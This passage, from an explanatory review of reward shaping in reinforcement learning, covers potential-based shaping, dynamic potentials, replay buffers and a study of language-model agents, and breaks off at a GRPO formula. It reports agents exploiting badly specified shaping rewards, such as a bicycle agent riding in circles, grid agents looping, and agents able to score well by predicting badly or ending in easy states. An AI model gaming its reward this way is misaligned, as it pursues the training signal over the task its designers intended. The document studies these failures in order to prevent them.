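# Reward shaping from imperfect predictions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

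## What reward shaping is, and how a forecast enters it

Reward shaping adds an extra reward to the one a learning agent already receives from its environment, to guide its learning. It is used in reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The extra reward often comes from a forecast, meaning an estimate of how much reward is still to come, how much one agent contributes to its team, or what the other agents will do next. Forecasts are wrong to varying degrees. An error may only slow the agents' learning, or it may leave them with the wrong behavior permanently, depending largely on where the forecast enters the learning process.

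### One learner

The agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The environment then produces a number, the reward r, and a new state s′, and the cycle repeats. A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions in each state, and it may involve chance. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward matters, and at γ = 1 a reward far in the future is worth as much as one now. The environment's own reward, called the true reward, measures how well the agent ends up behaving, whatever else the agent trains on.

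The value function V_π(s) is the return the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows policy π. The Q-function Q_π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows π. V* and Q* are these functions for the best policy. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally without further learning by taking the action with the highest Q* value in each state.

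Q-learning is a standard way of finding those numbers. The agent keeps a table of guesses, one for each pair of state and action, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracketed term is the gap between the old guess and a slightly better-informed one, which uses the reward received and the best guess about what follows. The learning rate η sets how much of the gap each update closes. The table converges to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

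Murphy illustrates the update with a corridor of three squares that has an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ = 0.9. All table entries start at zero. The first episode changes only the entry for stepping out of the bottom square, which becomes 1. In the second episode the middle square's entry rises to 0.9, and in the third the top square's rises to 0.81. In a corridor of a hundred squares, the starting square's entry would stay at zero until the agent's hundredth trip, even if the agent walked straight to the exit every time.

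### Several learners

A stochastic game extends this cycle to several agents. The game is still in one state at a time, but every agent picks an action, the joint action determines the next state (possibly with some randomness), and each agent gets its own reward. The rewards may be identical, as in a team, directly opposed, or anything in between.

The simplest approach is for each agent to run Q-learning by itself and treat the others as part of the environment. Such agents are independent learners. The trouble appears as soon as one writes down how the environment behaves from the position of agent 1 in a game of two:

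T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | s), summing over agent 2's actions a₂

Here T gives the probabilities of the next state under the game's fixed rules. But π₂, the other agent's policy, changes as agent 2 learns, so T₁ changes too. This is called non-stationarity, and it means the convergence result for Q-learning no longer applies, because that result assumes a stationary environment.

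There is also no single best policy to converge to, because an agent's best policy depends on what the others do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing its policy alone. This is a fairly weak form of optimality. In the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs Murphy uses, the only equilibrium gives each player −3, although each would get −1 if both kept silent. There can also be several equilibria. In another textbook game, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other football. Going to either event together is an equilibrium, and the definition provides no way to choose between the two.

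### Sparse reward and the temptation to help

The agent in the corridor at least reached the exit. In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning it is zero almost everywhere, and an agent that starts by acting at random may go a very long time without finding a nonzero reward.

Jette Randløv's *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?", 1998) describes an agent that learned to balance a simulated bicycle by turning the handlebars and shifting its weight. Its only feedback was a penalty for falling over. In one run, its longest ride in the first 151 attempts was seven metres, and agents fell about 500 times on average before they could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Randløv blamed the slowness partly on how little feedback there was. A penalty after a fall doesn't show which of the preceding movements caused it, or what the agent should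 have done instead. But she also saw a large advantage in giving so little feedback, because the designer has to know only which states are good and which are bad, not how to get from one to the other.

The search for reward is harder with several agents. Suppose two robots must stand on two switches at the same moment to open a door, and random wandering puts each robot on its switch one step in a hundred. If they wander independently, the door opens on one step in ten thousand. With three robots and three switches, it opens on one in a million. A robot that finds its switch while its partner is elsewhere gets no reward. Abboud and Gal (2026), in *ARMS*, instead attribute the extra difficulty to non-stationarity and the way the agents keep adapting to one another. The two problems compound, because by the time the robots happen to open the door again, each may have a different policy from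 the one that worked before.

Shaping gives the agent feedback between true rewards. The designer adds a shaping signal F to the true reward r, and the agent trains on r + F. This gives up part of the advantage Randløv described, because the designer must have some idea of what progress looks like, and that idea may be wrong.

In the best-known case, a sequel to the balancing experiment, an agent had to balance a bicycle and also ride it to a goal (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*). At first the agent was rewarded for riding towards the goal and not penalised for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, collecting reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and losing none on the rest. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016),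 quote the paper's diagnosis that the reward function did in fact reward this behaviour. The learning algorithm had worked well, but the problem it was given was badly specified.

Klassen illustrates the mistake with a row of four states leading to a goal. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose we add a bonus of 3 for each step toward the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back still gives −1, so the agent gains 1 by taking one of each. Without discounting, it can repeat this until its total exceeds anything it could get by finishing. Subtracting 3 for each step back removes the gain, because the two steps then total −2. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this fix as potential-based shaping, which assigns each state a number Φ, adds F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from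 s to s′, and leaves the best policies unchanged.

### Where a forecast can enter

Randløv and Alstrøm wrote their shaping signal by hand. A forecast replaces the designer's hunch with an estimate, usually one that a neural network has learned from experience. Let f(s) be such an estimate, and assume for simplicity that it predicts the future return from state s. There are several ways to use f, and only some of them change the reward.

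| Use of the forecast | Reward the agent trains on | What the forecast acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | r + γf(s′) − f(s) | The reward, through differences between states |
| Bonus | r + c·f(s′), with a weight c | The reward, directly |
| Guidance for a separate policy | r | Which actions the agent tries |
| Auxiliary prediction loss | r | The network's internal features |

The corridor shows how much the first two rows differ. Its exact values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, in order towards the rewarded exit, and 0 once the agent has left. If a forecast gets all of these right and is used as a potential, every step towards the rewarded exit yields exactly 0, while a step back from the middle square yields 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9, or −0.171. The agent can tell a wrong move from a right one immediately, in its first episode, without waiting for the value to propagate back from the exit.

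Suppose we add the same perfect forecast to the reward as a bonus, with c = 1. Moving back and forth between the last two squares earns 0.9 and 1 in alternation forever, which comes to about 9.5 after discounting. Leaving earns 1 once, so the agent will keep moving back and forth. This is the same problem as in the bicycle example, except that here the forecast is correct and the fault is in how it enters the reward. In this corridor, a weight below about 0.1 would make leaving worthwhile again, but a designer who does not already know the values has no easy way to find that threshold.

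Some bonuses fade during training. Murphy describes exploration bonuses, which are large for actions the agent has rarely tried in a given state and shrink as it gains experience. A learned signal can also replace the true reward entirely, which Abboud and Gal count as shaping too. The agent's training signal then contains no true reward to offset the forecast's errors, and the true reward can correct them only indirectly, through whatever procedure trains the forecast.

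In guidance for a separate policy, the forecast picks, or helps pick, the actions that gather experience, and another policy learns from that experience using only the true reward. Q-learning allows this because its update uses the highest estimated value among the next actions, regardless of which one the agent takes. According to Murphy, the experience can come from any source, even the logs of an existing system that does no learning. A bad forecast can still lead the agent to waste time in useless parts of the environment, and if the agent never tries some action, the condition for convergence fails.

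An auxiliary prediction loss is easy to confuse with shaping because it can use the same forecast. The policy network also predicts something, such as a partner's next move, and training minimises the sum of the ordinary learning loss and the prediction error. The extra task influences which features the network extracts from its input, which can help or hurt performance, but the prediction adds nothing to the agent's reward. An experiment in which predicting the partner improved performance is therefore evidence about shaping only if the prediction went into the reward.

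### What "misleads" can mean

A misleading shaping signal can do mild harm by slowing learning, so that the agents find policies as good as they would have found without it, but later. The natural measure is regret, the return lost while learning compared with following the best policy throughout. If the corridor forecast had its values in reverse order and was used as a potential, stepping back would at first look better than stepping forward, and the agent would need enough experience of the real exit to correct this error.

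Multiple agents can also converge on a worse equilibrium. Suppose two agents get 10 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. Both matching choices are equilibria. A forecast that makes B look attractive early on can lead both agents to choose B, and from then on neither gains by switching alone, even if the designer removes the shaping signal. The game and its equilibria are unchanged. Learning may even have been quick, so a steep learning curve doesn't show that the agents reached the better equilibrium.

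In the remaining sense, shaping changes the objective, so the policy that is best for r + F is not best for r. This is called bias, and the bicycle is the standard example. More training makes the problem worse, because a more competent agent collects the misplaced reward more efficiently. In a game, the corresponding harm is that the shaped rewards have different Nash equilibria from the true ones, a risk central to Abboud and Gal's work.

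The agents' behavior alone often doesn't show which of these has happened. In Abboud and Gal's experiments, where agents had to find paths across a grid while a network learned the shaping signal from their experience, some agents also started moving back and forth. Abboud and Gal traced this to too little exploration, which had let the learned signal start reinforcing the cycles, and more exploration reduced the problem. More exploration would not have helped in the bicycle example, because the bonus was fixed and the agent could only have found better ways to circle.

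## Potential-based shaping and why a wrong forecast can leave the best policy unchanged

A perfect forecast, paid as a bonus, kept the agent in the corridor forever. The reverse can also happen: a badly wrong forecast, used as a potential, can leave the best policy exactly as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell proved this for one learner. Take the potential-based shaping signal

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

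with any fixed Φ. Every policy that is best for r + F is then also best for r, and vice versa.

Φ does not have to resemble the true value function, which makes the theorem attractive to people who can't fully check the sources of their forecasts. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), for example, builds its potential with help from a vision-language model and relies on the ordering of policies staying the same whether or not the potential is correct.

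### Why the shaping rewards cancel

Suppose the agent follows some path s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. With discounting, the shaping signal adds this to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Multiplying out the brackets gives γΦ(s₁) once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the same goes for γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term. The agent receives a state's potential when it arrives and gives it back when it leaves, at exactly the same discount. After T steps only two terms remain:

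γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The first of these also disappears. If the task goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, provided that γ is below 1 and Φ stays within some finite range. If the task ends, the designer sets Φ to 0 in the final state (forgetting this can break the guarantee). That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Averaging over all the paths a policy π might produce gives, with a prime for the shaped version,

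V′_π(s) = V_π(s) − Φ(s)

Q′_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − Φ(s)

In any given state, potential-based shaping lowers the value of every policy and every action by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal. A policy that falls 2 short of the best on the true reward also falls 2 short on the shaped reward. This is useful because learners often stop before they reach the best policy.

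The shaping terms cancel along each path, so the best policy stays the same however much of the state the agent can see. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee to agents that see only a small window of a grid, while the potential is computed from the whole map.

With discounting, potential-based shaping can reward an agent for going in a circle, although people often summarise the theorem as saying that it never does. A loop of L steps that starts and ends in s earns (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive when Φ(s) is negative. If Φ(s) = −20 and γ = 0.9, a two-step loop earns 3.8. The agent still can't gain overall by looping, because any complete path from s earns a total of 20 in discounted shaping rewards. An agent that loops once gets 3.8 of that from the loop and 16.2 from the rest of its path.

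### A forecast that is wrong by 30

An agent with discount factor γ = 0.9 can go left or right. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 6. Going right gives no reward and leads to a middle state, where the only action gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Going right is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent should go right.

Now suppose a forecast puts the middle state at −20. The correct value is 10, so the forecast is off by 30 and has the wrong sign. Set Φ to −20 there and to 0 everywhere else. The step into the middle state now earns 0.9 × (−20) = −18, and the step out earns 10 + 20 = 30. The return from going right is

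−18 + 0.9 × 30 = 9

The agent loses 18 on entering the state and gains 20 one step later, which is worth 18 after discounting. Any other number x in place of −20 would also cancel, since 0.9x + 0.9(10 − x) = 9.

If the designer instead adds the −20 directly to the reward on arrival, no later shaping term cancels it. Going right is then worth −20 + 9 = −11, so the agent goes left.

| How the −20 enters | Reward for left | First step right | Second step right | Return from going right |
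|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 6 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| As a potential | 6 | −18 | 30 | 9 |
| As a bonus on arrival | 6 | −20 | 10 | −11 |

This bonus does harm without a loop like the bicycle's, even though the agent can collect it only once per episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes the same point about one-time milestone bonuses, since they can still change the path the agent prefers.

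Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a nine-by-nine grid to a goal. In one condition, as in the bicycle example, they rewarded the agent for every increase in Φ but did not penalize decreases. They calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighboring squares could be worth about 2.0 after discounting, while reaching the goal was worth at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned the task. When they used the straight-line distance to the goal as a proper potential, they found no clear difference from training on the true reward alone. A potential based on the shortest open route sped up learning in the version with lava.

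The γ in F must also match the γ in the learner's own update, as Devlin and Kudenko (2011) specify in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*. Parr (2024) notes in the lecture *Shaping* that people sometimes leave γ out of F. In the left-right example, that would make F = Φ(s′) − Φ(s), and right would be worth −20 + 0.9 × 30 = 7. The agent would still go right, but right's margin over left would shrink from 3 to 1. With a forecast of −40, right would be worth 5 and the agent would go left.

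### Why no other form is always safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If no Φ exists for which F equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for at least one choice of transition probabilities and true rewards, a policy that is best for r + F is not best for r.

Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give a compact proof. They were writing about games, but their construction needs only one agent with a choice to make. From state 1 the agent can go straight to state 3, where everything stops, or take a detour through state 2. The difference in shaping rewards between the detour and the direct route is

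Δ = F(1, 2) + γF(2, 3) − F(1, 3)

If F is potential-based, Δ is 0 because both routes begin and end in the same state. If F depends on the two states but isn't potential-based, some choice of states makes Δ nonzero. If Δ is positive, the detour collects more shaping reward. With a true reward of Δ/2 for the direct route and 0 for the detour, the direct route is better by Δ/2 on the true reward, but the detour is better by Δ/2 on the shaped reward. If Δ is negative, the same argument works with the routes swapped and |Δ|/2 as the reward.

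The proof constructs the true rewards after F is known, so that F changes the best policy. In a particular environment, an F that isn't potential-based may still leave the best policy unchanged. In the left-right example, a bonus of −2 on arrival isn't potential-based, but right is worth 7 and remains the best choice. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that every non-trivial environment has shaping rewards that preserve the best policy without being potential-based.

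For a single known environment, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe exactly which changes are harmless. A new reward r′ has the same best policies as r if and only if there is a function Ψ over states for which

E[r′ + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

holds for every state and action, with equality for the actions that are best under r and for no others. E stands for the average over possible next states, and Ψ turns out to be the best value function for the new reward. With the −2 bonus, Ψ is 7 at the start and 10 in the middle state. Left pays 6, which is below 7, so the condition holds. With the −20 bonus, equality for right would force Ψ to be −11 at the start, and left would then violate the inequality.

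This test is exact, but applying it requires knowing which actions are already best, and a designer who knows that has little use for a forecast. Forbes and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this problem by using the learner's own value estimates. Their method adjusts a bonus only where those estimates indicate that it would make a bad action look good or a good one look bad. It beat several potential-based methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very sparse rewards. However, their main proof assumes exact values, so in practice the agent's protection from a wrong forecast depends on how accurate its value estimates are. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy without such estimates.

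### A wrong potential as a wrong starting point

The cancellation explains why the best policy stays the same, but not how shaping affects a learner during training. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) answers this for Q-learning by comparing two agents. One trains on r + F and starts with every entry in its Q-table at, say, zero. The other trains on r alone, but its entries for each state s start at Φ(s). If the two have the same experiences, their tables always change by the same amounts.

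A single update is enough to see why. Write D(s, a) for the total change in an entry since the start, and suppose that the two agents have had the same changes so far. The error that the second agent corrects is

r + γ max[Φ(s′) + D(s′, a′)] − Φ(s) − D(s, a)

The maximum is over the next actions a′, and Φ(s′) is the same for all of them, so it can come out of the maximum:

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max D(s′, a′) − D(s, a)

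This is the same error that the first agent corrects, with F written out. The two agents agree at the start because neither table has changed, and each update keeps them in agreement.

The agents' Q-values differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The agents therefore behave the same way if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. Most common rules do this, including ε-greedy, which usually takes the highest-valued action but occasionally picks at random, and softmax, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence also holds when several agents learn at once.

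In the left-right example, the second agent initially values the step from the middle state at −20. Let the learning rate be 1, so that each update replaces the old entry. The agent's first trip to the right sets the value of going right to 0.9 × (−20) = −18, and then the reward of 10 replaces the −20. The second trip sets the value of going right to 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is correct. The shaped agent's entry for going right also moves from 0 to −18 and then to 9. An agent with the plain bonus receives −20 on every arrival, so its estimate settles at −11.

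A wrong potential is thus a wrong initial belief, which experience can correct. A wrong bonus distorts the experience itself.

The agent has to explore to get that experience. After its first trip, its estimate for going right is −18, and a purely greedy agent would never go right again. An ε-greedy agent that acts at random one time in ten would go right about once in twenty episodes, and it needs only one more trip. In a larger environment, it might need a long sequence of such random moves. Parr describes the damage from a terrible potential as limited, because the best policy stays the same, while *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. Both are right, but Parr's point is much less reassuring when training time is fixed, because the agent may not learn the best policy before training ends.

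Wiewiora recommends that anyone using a table of values initialise it with the potential and skip the shaping rewards. A neural network has no separate entries to set, which is one reason shaping remains useful, but this also makes the equivalence between shaping and initialisation less exact. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes the conditions for the equivalence as unrealistically strict.

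Khabibullaev and Dandekar derive a version for actor-critic methods, in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates values. The actor gets the same learning signal with and without shaping if shaping lowers the critic's estimates by exactly Φ(s). But a new critic has to learn this difference, which may be hard if Φ depends on something the critic can't observe. Rescaling rewards during training, as they did in their experiments, makes the match only approximate. The forecast may also change as the agents learn, and then no single set of starting values can replace it. Bahrpeyma (2026) emphasises in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee covers fixed potentials.

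### Advice about actions

A potential over states gives all the actions in a state the same starting value. Even with the ideal potential, Φ = V*, the agent can't know whether to go left or right until it has tried at least one of them. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that, even with this potential, how easily the agent then recognises the better action depends on the initial Q-values.

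Many forecasts are about actions, for example that passing the ball is better than shooting. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action too. This is potential-based advice:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the agent's next action. Another version uses the previous action instead, so the agent doesn't need to know its next action.

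The sum cancels as before, but what remains is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. For each state and action,

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

The shaping signal no longer lowers the values of all actions equally, and it lowers those of the recommended actions most. Suppose the advice correctly favors going right, with Φ(start, right) = 5 and Φ = 0 for everything else. The first step to the right now earns −5, so going right is worth 4, while going left is still worth 6. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q′ will go left, against the correct advice.

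The remedy is to pick the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which adds the potential back. Right then scores 4 + 5 = 9 against 6 for left. This also makes the advice effective from the beginning, when Q′ is still zero everywhere and the choice depends only on Φ. Q-learning needs the same adjustment inside its update, where the best next action is selected. With both adjustments, the agent behaves like an ordinary Q-learner whose table starts at Φ(s, a). If the advice had wrongly put the 5 on left, the agent would start by going left and switch after exploring enough to learn that right is worth 9.

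Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) stress in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* that the guarantee depends on adding the potential back. This is easy to overlook because the formula looks like the one for states. Methods that adjust a policy directly towards a higher shaped return may never compare Q-values. If they train on this signal without an equivalent correction, they will tend to learn against the advice.

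*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) tried to extend the same protection to any extra reward. Its method learns a changing advice potential whose differences are meant to reproduce the designer's extra reward. The necessity result gives reason to doubt this protection, because if the method reproduced an arbitrary reward exactly, the agent would be training on r plus that reward, which would change the best policy in some environment. Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that the method can change the best policy. Forbes and colleagues (2024) explain that the conversion protects the first action on a path, but later actions may no longer be the best ones for the true reward.

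## How a learned, changing forecast can lose that protection

Potential-based shaping is safe because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on arriving. Over an episode of N steps, the discounted shaping rewards sum to just γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). Three properties of a learned forecast can each leave a term that doesn't cancel: the neural network may give the last state a nonzero value, its outputs change with each update, and its inputs may include the agent's own behavior.

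### The end of the episode

The term γᴺΦ(s_N) depends on the state where the agent finishes, and therefore on its actions. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an agent that can finish in either of two states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while the other has no reward and a potential of 1,000. The last step is then worth 100 + 10γ or 1,000γ, so for any γ above 10/99 (about 0.1) the shaped agent prefers the state with no reward.

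The remedy is to set the potential to zero when an episode ends. Bahrpeyma notes that designers must impose this explicitly on a learned potential, because training doesn't guarantee it. The rule also applies when an episode runs out of time, whatever state the agent is in. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that continue past it.

Two simpler fixes don't work. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving the last step unshaped, but shaping on that step also subtracts the potential of the second-to-last state, so omitting it only moves the problem back by one step. Giving all final states the same potential C is safe only without discounting. In the earlier left-right example, going left ends the episode at once with 6, and going right takes two steps and is worth 9. With C = 40, left is worth 6 + 0.9 × 40 = 42 and right is worth 9 + 0.81 × 40 = 41.4. The agent goes left because the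 40 comes sooner and is discounted less.

In a game, the leftover term can create a new Nash equilibrium. Grześ considers two agents with shared rewards. The first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one, which gives 10 if the agents' next actions match and −10 if they don't. A mismatch is not an equilibrium, because the first agent would do better on the safe route. But suppose the game ends after a mismatch and a forecast gives that final state a potential of M. Without discounting, a mismatch then gives a total of M − 10. If M is above 20, this is more than the agents get by matching, and neither gains by switching alone.

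### A discount factor that differs from the learner's

Suppose the shaping signal uses a discount factor β and the learner uses γ. The signal then splits into two parts:

βΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (β − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is a proper shaping signal and cancels as usual. The rest is an extra reward for arriving in s′, which no later term cancels. In the left-right example with a forecast of −20, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, this extra reward is −2, so leaving γ out of F lowered the value of going right from 9 to 7.

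The bonus recurs, so it can matter even if it is small at each step. If β = 1, an agent that stays in one state forever collects (1 − γ)Φ per step, which adds up to Φ after discounting. The agent keeps the potential that should have been deducted, so a forecast that is too high for a useless state gives it a reason to stay there.

In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory, with a discount of 1 in the shaping signal and, in most experiments, 0.95 in the learners. They acknowledged that the guarantee requires the two discounts to be equal, but judged the practical effect negligible in their case because of an experiment that used 1 for both. This is weak evidence for other systems, because that experiment also used a different task and because the agents trained only on differences in potential, with no separate true reward for the mismatch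 to distort.

### A potential that depends on what the agent does

Learned signals often depend on more than the current state. A curiosity bonus, for example, depends on everything the agent has seen so far. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore let the potential depend on anything at all and ask what would still keep the best policies the same. Counting from step t, the shaping rewards add up to

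γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t

The best policies stay the same if the expected value of this expression doesn't depend on the action at step t. A fixed potential over states that is zero at the end of the episode meets this condition, because the first term is then zero and the rest depends only on the state the agent was in before it acted.

The condition can fail if the potential scores the agent's own predictions. Suppose an agent makes a prediction at every step, Φ_t is the accuracy of that prediction, and there is no discounting. The shaping rewards over an episode then add up to the accuracy of the last prediction minus that of the first. The agent can raise this total in ways unrelated to the task, by predicting badly at the start or by ending in a state that is easy to predict.

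Forbes and colleagues also propose a way to make such bonuses safe. The agent receives its bonuses as usual, but on the last step the method subtracts all of them, scaled up to offset discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first two steps of a three-step episode. Discounted to the first step, the bonuses total 1.9. On the third step, the method subtracts 1.9/0.81, or about 2.35, which also discounts to 1.9. The bonuses can still influence early exploration, before the agent has learned about the subtraction. In two small grid environments, this method stopped agents from settling on a policy that was worse on the true reward. The proof requires that a bonus not depend on actions the agent takes later. In a longer paper from the same year, Forbes and colleagues note that this rules out most bonuses for "empowerment", which reward an agent for its influence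 over future states.

### Forecasts updated during training

A forecast that improves with experience doesn't have one fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that this need not matter. They add the time to the potential:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived in s, and t′ is when it arrives in s′. The potential subtracted when the agent leaves s must be the one computed when it arrived, even if the forecast has since changed. The terms then cancel as before and leave −Φ(s₀, t₀), so the best policies of a single agent and the Nash equilibria of several agents stay the same.

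In the left-right example, suppose the forecast for the middle state is −20 when the agent arrives and 5 by the time it leaves. The table gives the shaped reward for each step, depending on which forecast is used.

| Forecast used for the middle state | Step in | Step out | Return from going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 for both steps | −18 | 30 | 9 |
| −20 for the step in, 5 for the step out | −18 | 5 | −13.5 |
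| 5 for the step in, −20 for the step out | 4.5 | 30 | 31.5 |
| 5 for both steps | 4.5 | 5 | 9 |

The error in the second row is γ times the change in the forecast, or 0.9 × (−20 − 5) = −22.5. This is enough to send the agent left, even though the forecast had improved. The mistake is easy to make because the obvious program runs the current network on both s and s′ at every step. If the network changes between steps, it gives the middle state one value on arrival and another on departure. The program should instead store the arrival value and subtract it on the next step.

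Devlin and Kudenko tested whether an agent can converge when its potential never does, which some researchers had thought impossible before this proof. Their agents received −1 per step and 100 at the goal of a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps. One version of the shaping drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time the agent entered a square. Another drew it between 0 and the square's distance from the goal, so squares farther away tended to have higher potentials. Averaged over 100 repetitions, both groups of agents still learned the 41-step route, but they took longer than agents without shaping. The uniformly random potential slowed them more than the distance-based one, which was misleading overall but gave correct advice in parts of the maze where the route leads away from the goal.

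Their second experiment used almost the same two-agent game as Grześ's, with a reward of 5 instead of 9 for the safe route. Each agent had its own random potentials. In one condition, the mismatch state's potential was always between 35 and 50, while all other states had potentials between 0 and 15, so the shaping rewards were often larger than any reward in the game. The agents still never settled on the mismatch. They also found the best outcome more often than unshaped agents, which did so less than ten percent of the time. The random potentials contained no useful information about the game, so they must have helped by changing how the agents explored.

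Devlin and Kudenko also proved that no set of starting Q-values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, which can keep pushing the agent in new directions throughout training.

Bahrpeyma interprets the guarantee more narrowly when the potential depends on the learner. If the potential changes on a fixed schedule, adding the time to the state is enough. If it depends on the learner's value estimates or memory, the state must include those too. Shaping that preserves the best policies in this much larger problem doesn't necessarily preserve them in the original environment. Many learned forecasts depend on the learner in this way, so storing the right numbers is necessary for them but may not be sufficient.

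### Old forecasts in the replay buffer

Many algorithms store past transitions in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. The agent in the example may have visited the middle state once when the forecast was −20 and again when it was 5. The buffer then contains the steps in the first and last rows of the table. Each complete visit gives the correct return of 9, but Q-learning updates the value of each step separately. If a sample contains the step into the middle state from the early visit and the step out of it from the later one, the learner gets −18 + 0.9 × 5 = −13.5. The opposite combination gives 31.5. These errors average out if each step is sampled equally often from both visits, but nothing ensures this, especially when transitions with large errors are sampled more often.

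Updating only part of the buffer can cause the same problem. If a program recomputes the potential on arrival but keeps the old potential on departure, the two no longer cancel, even over a single visit. The third row of the table shows the result for the example.

The fix is to store the true reward separately and recompute both potentials with the current forecast whenever the learner uses a transition. Every step is then shaped with the same fixed potential, so the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell applies. In the example, every stored visit then gets the values in the last row.

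Recomputing still doesn't give the learner a stable target. When the forecast changes from −20 to 5, the correct shaped value of the middle state falls from 30 to 5, although nothing in the environment has changed. The learner has to relearn this value after each update. Bahrpeyma describes the result as a sequence of separate shaping problems, each of which is safe, and notes that the theory doesn't cover how well a neural network learns through such a sequence. Freezing the forecast for a while and emptying the buffer before each change might help, but it discards experience. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compared these options.

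These details are often hard to check from published descriptions. For example, the vision-language-model method from the previous section retrains its potential periodically and recomputes the rewards in its buffer. Bahrpeyma could not tell whether it recomputes both terms, and so did not verify the claim that the method preserves the best policy.

### When the learner rescales its rewards

These conditions all concern the sum of rewards over an episode. But some algorithms rescale rewards before learning from them, so even a small sum can have a large influence. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) shows how much damage this can do. Wang trained language models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters as agents, mainly on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld) and a simulated online shop (WebShop). The experiments were single-agent, so they provide no direct evidence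 about how agents affect one another.

At each step, the agent also predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location and whether any objects would be visible. A program compared this prediction with the actual observation and assigned a score Φ_t between 0 and 1. The agent's extra reward was λ(Φ_t − Φ_{t−1}), with λ = 0.1. Over an episode, these extra rewards add up to at most 0.1, compared with 10 for completing a household task.

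Although the formula looks like potential-based shaping, Φ depended on the agent's policy because it scored the agent's own predictions. Wang points out that Ng's theorem therefore did not apply, so the results don't contradict it. To find out when such a reward is dangerous, Wang ran 74 training arms, which either delivered the same prediction signal in different ways or served as controls. Predictions about the outcomes were on public record before the corresponding runs finished.

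The learning algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is common in training language models. It runs several attempts at the same task and scores each one against the others in its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R + ε)

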